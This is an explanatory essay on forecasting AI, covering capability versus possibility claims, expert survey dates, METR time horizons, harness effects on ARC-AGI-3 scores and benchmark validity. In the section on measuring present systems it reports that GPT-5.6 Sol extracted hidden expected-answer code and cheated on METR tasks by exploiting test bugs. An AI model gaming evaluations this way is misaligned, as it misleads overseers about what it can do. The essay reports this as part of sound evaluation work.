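# Forecasting AI from its present capabilities: what could happen and what will happen

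## What a statement about AI's future can claim

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do in the coming years and how that will affect work, science, security and daily life. Governments use these forecasts to time regulation, companies to plan spending, and researchers to decide which dangers to study first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, covers several methods: expert surveys, prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes), models that extrapolate from computing power, and scenarios.

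Much AI forecasting starts from something AI systems can already do. It is easy to move carelessly from there to a statement about the future, because "could" and "will" commit the speaker to very different claims. For example, a company shows that a model can write an acceptable letter to an insurance customer, and a newspaper reports that AI will replace the people who write such letters. The company's test supports that prediction only together with a good deal of other evidence about prices, customers, regulators and timing.

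### One ability, stated four ways

A capability, in the strict sense, is what an AI system can do under stated test conditions, at a stated rate of success. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured one in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) performed more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

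The weakest claim about the future of this ability is that AI systems could one day do most text-based office tasks to an acceptable standard. This is a possibility claim, a statement that something could happen, with no probability attached. It is hard to refute because, if no model manages it by 2040, a defender can reply that nobody tried hard enough, and may be right. Refuting it requires identifying an obstacle, such as a proof that it is impossible, a physical limit, or a need for some resource that nobody can supply. A single working system would prove it. Possibility claims are therefore easy to make, but they are the right answer to someone who plans as if the thing cannot happen.

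Mertens and colleagues project that if recent trends in AI capability persist, the most advanced LLMs will complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" with 88% to 97% success by 2030. A projection states what would follow if named conditions held. If progress slows in 2027 and the success rate in 2030 turns out to be 80%, the projection is not wrong, because its condition failed. It would count against the projection if the trend continued and the success rate still fell outside that range, or if there were a flaw in the step from trend to number, such as a fitted curve of the wrong shape. Retelling the projection as "AI will do 97% of office work by 2030" drops the condition, keeps only the top of the range, and turns a success rate on text-based tasks into a share of all office work.

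A forecast states how probable an outcome is by a given date. Using the same material, and with 70% only as an illustration, a forecaster might write, "There is a 70% probability that by 31 December 2030 a publicly available model will succeed on at least 88% of these tasks, with experienced workers as judges." The forecaster must now judge whether the trend will persist, which the projection left open. A single outcome rarely shows such a forecast to be wrong, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single event. Testing any other forecast means checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, which requires a record of many forecasts.

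Forecasters can also estimate the probability of an outcome under a stated condition. Such a conditional forecast applies only if the condition is met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that six years of AI progress, as much as the field made from 2018 to 2024, would fit into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with unusual skill at prediction, gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. If AI systems never reach that level, the 18% estimate will not have been wrong, because it will not apply. Quoting it without the condition misrepresents it as a forecast for all scenarios.

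A scenario is a detailed account of one possible course of events, which people use to explore rather than to predict. For example, a scenario might begin in 2027, when a large insurer lets a model draft its letters to customers and complaints fall. Two rivals do the same, a regulator requires a named employee to sign every letter, and by 2030 the insurer's correspondence department has twelve employees, who spend most of their time signing letters. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about one in three, and 80% is a high estimate for a step as specific as the twelve employees. Since a scenario describes only what could happen, a different outcome does not refute it. It fails if its parts contradict one another or if it depends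 on something impossible, such as using more computer chips than the world's factories can make.

The wording of a statement doesn't reliably show whether it is about what could happen or what will happen. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor" would arrive by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites this prediction as evidence for acceleration. Despite the "could", it is a forecast, with a probability and a date. But it forecasts an ability, so it could come true without any AI system ever building a successor, if the system's owners never let it try. That makes the forecast hard to judge, because people would have to test for an ability that nobody had used, and they would first have to agree on the test.

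### From ability to effect

Several links connect what a system can do to a change in how people live:

- *Ability*: the system can perform the task, under stated conditions and at a stated rate of success.
- *Product*: a developer turns the ability into something that other people can obtain and operate.
- *Profitable use*: the result is worth more to the user than it costs, and the cost includes checking and correcting the output.
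- *Adoption*: a person or organisation decides to use the product.
- *Diffusion*: adoption, and intensive use, spreads through a society.
- *Social effect*: something changes for people at large, such as wages, prices, the pace of research or the number of accidents.

This order is typical but not strict. Companies often adopt a tool before they know whether it is profitable. A criminal with a dangerous capability can cause a social effect without profit or diffusion, so a forecaster worried about misuse has to establish fewer links than one worried about unemployment.

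Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, forecasts what AI will be able to do separately from how soon it will be used. Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of those jobs and actually doing half of them. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than three years and a 50% chance on less than ten. Adding ten years to 2034 gives roughly 2044, but the medians of two uncertain quantities do not simply add up. Because the forecasts are separate, anyone who thinks the result is too early can say which number they would change. For example, an economist who thinks technologies take decades to spread might accept all of Alexander's dates for AGI and reject only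 his estimate of the gap.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults and staff at Anthropic, where the researchers work. Of the staff, 91% expected that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this correlation was very similar. This suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect employment. However, Anthropic's staff do different work from most Americans, so being able to do 80% of it represents a different level of AI ability. The two groups' shared belief about unemployment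 could also be wrong.

### Possible, achievable, desirable

The distinction between what could happen and what will happen is older than today's AI. In *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about machines that would build things atom by atom, Drexler posed three questions about any future technology: what is possible, what is achievable, and what is desirable. Natural law limits what is possible. What is achievable also depends on where people are now and which steps are open to them, and what is desirable depends on what they want. For example, no known law of physics forbids a robot surgeon. Whether engineers can get there from present robots, with the money and time they are likely to have, is a separate question, as is whether patients should want one.

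None of this is a prediction. Drexler distinguishes predictions from statements about what is technologically possible. An engineer may have good grounds for thinking that a device would work and no idea whether anyone will build it. Drexler calls these statements of possibility "projections" and supports them with engineering arguments, a method he later called exploratory engineering. The term can be confusing, because demographers and economists use "projection" to mean a statement of what follows if named conditions hold, such as Mertens and colleagues' statement about 2030.

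In his foreword to Drexler's book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave two reasons why detailed long-term prediction fails. Nobody can foresee in detail which alternatives will become technically feasible, because anyone who could would probably be able to build them much sooner. The social changes along the way are just as hard to guess. He compared such prediction to building a tall, slender tower of reasoning, and proposed supporting each important step in several different ways before starting on the next. Claims that something is impossible can also be wrong. Drexler cites the biologist Garrett Hardin's report that some geneticists in 1959 called genetic engineering impossible, though it was an industry by the time Drexler wrote.

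### What AI researchers think is feasible

The best-known attempt to ask about ability alone is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. Two of the survey's questions are about the point when machines overtake people at everything.

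In the question about tasks, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the question about occupations, full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

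Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The table gives the years when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which are medians of the pooled distribution, not the median respondent's answers. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The fourth edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was sent out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its dates in the table come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

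| Edition | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The natural explanation for a gap of 69 years is that machines will be able to do everything by mid-century, but society will take two or three generations to put them to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives this explanation, saying that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked in disbelief whether the respondents really expected humanity to have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations".

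Slow adoption cannot explain the gap between 2047 and 2116, because both are defined as dates of feasibility, not of use. The occupations question is, if anything, worded more loosely, since it covers machines that "could be built" to do the work, which would include machines that nobody ever builds. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation, or very nearly. If one event brings another with it, the second must be at least as probable as the first by any given date. A consistent forecaster would therefore put the date for occupations no later than the date for tasks, or at most slightly later.

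Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and Portfolio reports the same uncertainty about the 2024 figures. They do list differences between the questions. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a respondent who feared a war or a collapse had reason to give a later date for occupations. The occupations question also came at the end of a series, after respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the job hardest to automate may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction not to consider adoption, but that would reflect how they read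 the question and would not justify treating the 69-year gap as an estimate of how long adoption takes.

A smaller change of wording also shifts the forecast dates by many years. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities.

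A single year from these surveys is therefore less informative than it seems. One remedy is to report a range across both questions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 data, pools them and gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling does not explain why the two questions produce different answers, but it keeps readers from choosing whichever date suits their argument. The range is wide even within one question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 on full automation of labour were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

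The sample needs as much care as the wording. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues where it found the researchers it invited. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared.

"Feasible" has more than one meaning within the survey. For 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website, Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not it would choose to. This definition hardly considers cost, so these dates concern ability alone. The two broad questions require machines that work "better and more cheaply" than people, so their dates already include much of the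 time needed to get from ability to profitable use. A forecaster who adds years to 2047 for the machines to become cheaper than workers therefore counts that delay twice. Forecasters still have to add time to both 2047 and 2116 for companies to adopt the machines and for their use to spread.

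## Establishing what present systems can do

One verified success proves that AI can do a task. A failed test shows only that a particular model failed with particular instructions, tools, running time and number of attempts. Somebody may get the same model to succeed by changing one of these, so the claim that AI can't do something is always a judgement. That judgement is stronger when many people with good reason to want success have tried different approaches and failed.

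A good test result does not by itself verify that a model has a capability. The model may have met the answers in its training data, someone may have run it a hundred times and shown only the best result, or the model may have found a way around the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that in one task GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, had extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. This is evidence that the model can extract hidden code, but not that it has the ability METR set out to measure.

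After a system genuinely succeeds at a test, a forecaster still needs to know how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, how often the system succeeds, how closely the test resembles the real work, and whether people with access to the system can use the ability.

### Elicitation: one model, two scores

Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and software that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, can have a very large effect on results. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) is made up of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores compare the number of actions a player takes with the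 number people need, so they are not percentages of games finished.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. A language model has no memory between requests, so the only information it has about earlier turns is what the harness sends back to it. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. Those two features mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard one. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

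OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, Sol was working out each game afresh on every move. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize later found the same pattern in its own tests of Astra. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude from the 7.8% that Sol could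 hardly learn a new game, since the harness was largely at fault.

Astra's two scores measure different things. The 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Since OpenAI uses the same kind of features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, that score is closer to what a customer gets. It is also the score to cite for a claim about what is possible, because such a claim depends on the best honest result.

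OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the press, including TNW, compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold rise and supports the conclusion that Astra is much better, but a forecaster who used 99.9% instead would get a much steeper trend.

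ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code. Astra built a route-finder for a maze game with guards, then a set of combat rules, then a model of the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter. That reservation is fair when comparing the model with people, but it matters less when forecasting what companies will do, because a company can buy the model and the tools together.

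### How often it has to work

Present AI systems succeed only some of the time at nearly everything they can do. METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to express this as one number, is the length of the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, using tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours.

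To estimate it, METR first times people with the relevant expertise on the tasks. Then the model attempts each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero) to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

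A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can differ greatly. On METR's original suite of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the first was a record at the time, while the second was about the same as for older models. The same test could therefore be reported as a leap or as no progress, depending on which horizon was used. Neither horizon measures how long the model can run, since a model may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, or may work all night on a short task and fail.

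Those two points fix the whole curve (k comes out at about 0.58), so we can read off the horizons at other success rates. At 99% the horizon is about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable, because a handful of faulty tasks could distort that end of the curve, but it shows that a five-hour horizon is little assurance to someone who needs a payroll done correctly every month. The curve also gives a 20% chance of success on tasks of about 52 hours. If attempts were independent, a fraudster who can try five times and needs to succeed once would have a two-in-three chance. In practice they are not independent, since a model that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will usually fail again, and 52 hours is well outside the range METR tested. The right success rate to use depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily the user can spot one. A programmer with good automatic checks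 can benefit from a model that is right half the time.

Measuring the horizon has become harder as models have improved. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested in its usual set-up, by exploiting bugs in the test or using prohibited methods. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
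|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures probably understates its ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. METR does not regard any of the three resulting values as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

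Honest models are also hard to measure. METR can tell where a model's ability ends only if the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she notes that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them.

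METR has revised its task suite twice in 2026. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added far longer tasks. Drawing on reports in The Information and MIT Technology Review, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times behind that figure are estimates, and Faisal gives neither a success rate nor a confidence interval for it, so the figure cannot serve as a record of what these models can do.

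### Whether the test resembles the work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think benchmarks have a more basic problem than noise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay mainly about why AI will spread slowly, they argue that benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers spend their days on other tasks, such as finding out what a client wants.

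Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks err in one direction rather than at random, which would make this complaint more serious. A task gets into a benchmark because its answers are easy to mark, and such tasks usually have a clear question, all the necessary information and a definite end. Professional work often has none of these. Lee makes a similar point about METR's tasks. In a workplace, each task is connected to others, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree at the end about whether anybody did the job well.

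The way developers train models strengthens the objection. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Models therefore improve fastest on tasks that are also easy to use as benchmarks.

The best reply is that nearly all of this is true but doesn't make the scores useless. A test that barely resembles the work can still predict how well a system will do it, as long as test scores and performance at the work rise and fall together, and researchers can measure whether they do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addressed part of this by estimating horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs. The horizons differed enormously between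 domains, but most of them were growing. Several groups have also made tests out of real work.

Two of these tests gave very different results in autumn 2025. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations for tasks from their work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals then compared the models' work with the experts' without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, including animation, architecture and game development. The best AI agent, Manus, produced work that a reasonable client would have accepted on 2.5% of them.

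The two results are compatible because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval tasks were well described and came with the necessary files, and the result was mostly a document. The Remote Labor Index required a finished project, often with video, sound or three-dimensional models that the agent could not easily inspect, and one corrupt file was enough to fail it. GDPval is therefore more useful for forecasting how AI will handle memos, and the Remote Labor Index for forecasting its effect on freelance animators. Both results come from models that developers have since replaced, and OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 as early as December 2025. The two results are therefore better evidence of how much the choice of task matters than of what AI can do now.

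Newer evidence comes from the November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often AI agents completed the research tasks of the company's own staff without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves a model to its users. By October the agents completed a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on this work was somewhere around two or three hours, compared with the working week that Faisal reports for METR's new suite.

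Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data prove the benchmarks mislead. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

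Part of this gap may come from how task length is measured. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take when new to the problem, and Naam says an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI estimated its task lengths for people who know the code well, the gap could shrink from a factor of 33 to about three. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are also extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured on METR's tasks. The factor of 33 is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would remove the gap altogether. According to Faisal, OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the easily checked ones in METR's original suite.

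METR's new suite includes some tasks that depend on judgement, and the early results also support the critics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these additions and said the results did not surprise him. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, a year after rating every model "clearly below the bar".

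Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to be right that a score on tidy tasks doesn't measure the share of real work that AI can do. The evidence for ignoring the trend in scores is much weaker, since success on OpenAI's own messy tasks doubled in seven months. Low scores can also mislead as easily as high ones. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores 12% on their benchmark of tasks from lucrative fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. They set out to build a test hard enough for the best models, so the 12% reflects their choice of tasks as much as AI's ability to do a chip designer's job.

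### Whether a capable model makes its users capable

The tests described so far measure what a model does by itself or with its tools. Some forecasts depend instead on what a person can do with the model's help, which can differ from what the model does alone. In biology, for example, many people worry that chatbots will help amateurs make dangerous viruses, partly because models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge.

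Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked in a biology laboratory on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core of the process, compared with 6.6% in the group without them.

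These percentages correspond to four and five people. With so few successes, the trial would have missed the difference more often than not even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%. The intermediate results, however, slightly favor AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

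The trial counts against the view that in mid-2025 a chatbot could turn an average beginner into a competent virologist. It provides no such evidence about trained biologists, who may know better what to ask. The asymmetry between success and failure applies here too, because the set-up that failed included the users, who were novices and may not have known how to get the best out of the models. Those models are also more than a year old. A forecaster writing in late 2026 can cite the trial as evidence that good answers from a chatbot do not automatically give users skill in the lab, but not as a measurement of what present models add.

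### Recording a present capability

A forecast should start from a written record of the ability it relies on, with enough detail for another person to repeat the test or object to it. The record below uses Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score as an example. Where nobody has tested something, the entry should read "not tested", since an empty entry is easy to mistake for a "no".

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
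| System and date | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Task | Unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, from a set that ARC Prize does not fully publish |
| Set-up and cost | Provider Adapter harness, high reasoning effort, about $19,000 |
| Result | 99.9% on a scale of efficiency compared with people |
| Same task, other set-up | 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort |
| How the testers judged success | Levels completed, and actions used compared with human players |
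| Who measured it | ARC Prize; OpenAI designed the memory features |
| Differences from real work | The games have fixed rules and a definite goal |
| Effect on what users can do | Not tested |

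## Arguing that an ability not yet shown is feasible

Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, so a forecast about an ability that AI has not yet shown has to rest on an argument. A forecaster can design the system on paper from established science, extend a measured trend, or compare what the task needs with the resources people will have. These arguments fail in different ways, so it matters which one a forecast relies on.

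### Designing with known science

Exploratory engineering is Drexler's method for supporting statements about what is possible. It borrows the first stage of ordinary engineering, in which a designer works out on paper whether something could function. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that exploratory design leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product. The designer uses only well-tested laws, assumes better tools than anyone has yet, and leaves wide margins for error. The result is a lower bound on what future engineers should be able to do, and they may do better by means the designer never thought of.

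Spaceflight is the best case for the method. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's account of it. In the early 20th century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. The central calculation is short. In the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903,

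Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

The rocket equation, Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁), relates the speed a rocket gains, Δv, to the speed of its exhaust, v, and its mass before and after it burns its fuel, m₀ and m₁. Reaching orbit takes roughly 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air, and a good chemical fuel gives an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s. A single-stage rocket must therefore be 23 times as heavy before the burn as after it, which leaves about 4% of its initial mass for tanks, engines and cargo. If two stages each provide half the speed, the ratio for each is only 4.8, which leaves 21% for the stage's structure and everything it carries. If the tanks turn out heavier than expected, the designer can add a third stage. Engineers who did these calculations could be confident that reaching orbit was possible decades before Sputnik did it in 1957.

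The margins matter because an engineer only has to show that one quantity exceeds another. Drexler gives the example of a suspension bridge, whose designer does not need to know the exact stress in a cable or the exact stress that would break it, as long as the cable's stress is safely below its breaking point.

The method fails without a mature theory. Drexler illustrates this with Leonardo da Vinci, who understood levers and gears. Leonardo's ball bearings came into use some three hundred years later, once people could make hard and accurate parts. But his flying machines could never have worked as he described them, because nobody in his time could calculate the forces on a wing. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on a similar method, excludes breakthroughs in weather forecasting for the same reason, since they would require new science as well as better engineering.

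No established theory predicts what a neural network of a given size will be able to do, so nobody can design an artificial mathematician on paper as engineers once designed rockets. Most questions about AI's abilities have this problem. Designing on paper works much better for the physical side of AI, including data centres, chips and power supplies.

Showing that a design is sound doesn't establish when it will be built. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection to Drexler's work on atom-by-atom manufacturing in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013). He accepts nearly all of Drexler's engineering, but points out that it is equally consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or ten times more slowly for millennia, before reaching the limits Drexler describes. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first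 book, and so had one to three centuries to go. (At a constant pace, his percentages leave between 63 and 243 years.) Drexler wrote as if the technology would arrive suddenly, but his only argument for this was that the finished machines would work fast.

Hanson's own dates assume a steady pace, which is also questionable. One reader commented on the post that a century or two sounds right if human minds do the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up. That may be true, but showing it would take a separate argument about AI, which the design for a molecular factory doesn't contain.

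### Extending a measured trend

Extrapolation supplies a rate of growth. The forecaster picks a quantity that people have measured in the same way for several years, fits a curve, and extends it for as long as the causes of the growth seem likely to last. This method suits the computation used to train the largest language models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all, because developers have used more chips, better chips and longer training runs. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so much of next year's computing capacity is already under construction.

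Trends in ability are less dependable because a new method can change the rate of improvement. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models without that training gained 6 points a year. Extending the slower trend for two years would have given a gain of 12 points instead of 28.

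The method is least reliable for tasks that AI can hardly do. If the odds of success on a task rise tenfold each year, a success rate of 0.1% becomes 1%, then 9%, 50% and 91%. Someone who draws a straight line through the first two points would expect to wait another 54 years for 50%, but the true wait is two years. Real scores can rise this abruptly, as OpenAI's did on ARC-AGI-3 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

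Often an ability has no past scores from which to extrapolate. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a table from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, showing what AI systems could and couldn't do at the time. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities people cared about most by 2025. It may have been a good guide to AI in 2016, and would have misled only readers who took it as a list of the abilities that would improve.

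Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. But for forecasts more than a few years ahead, he advises against anchoring on AI's present abilities, or even on their rate of improvement. His evidence is somewhat one-sided, because it consists of abilities that AI did acquire. A forecaster in 2016 could have listed many abilities that AI lacked, and AI still lacks some of them, such as keeping an ordinary house clean. A score near zero is compatible with a breakthrough next year and with decades of failure. In autumn 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, and extrapolating from that score could not have shown which would follow.

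### Arguing from what the brain uses

For such tasks Erdil proposes starting from the difficulty of the task itself. A human brain can do it, so some physical system can, and the brain's resources give an idea of what is sufficient. His measure is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. For any mental task that people perform, he argues, the following should be enough:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the system, roughly what the brain is thought to do.
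- 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, since a person of about 30 has lived for a billion seconds.
- As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.
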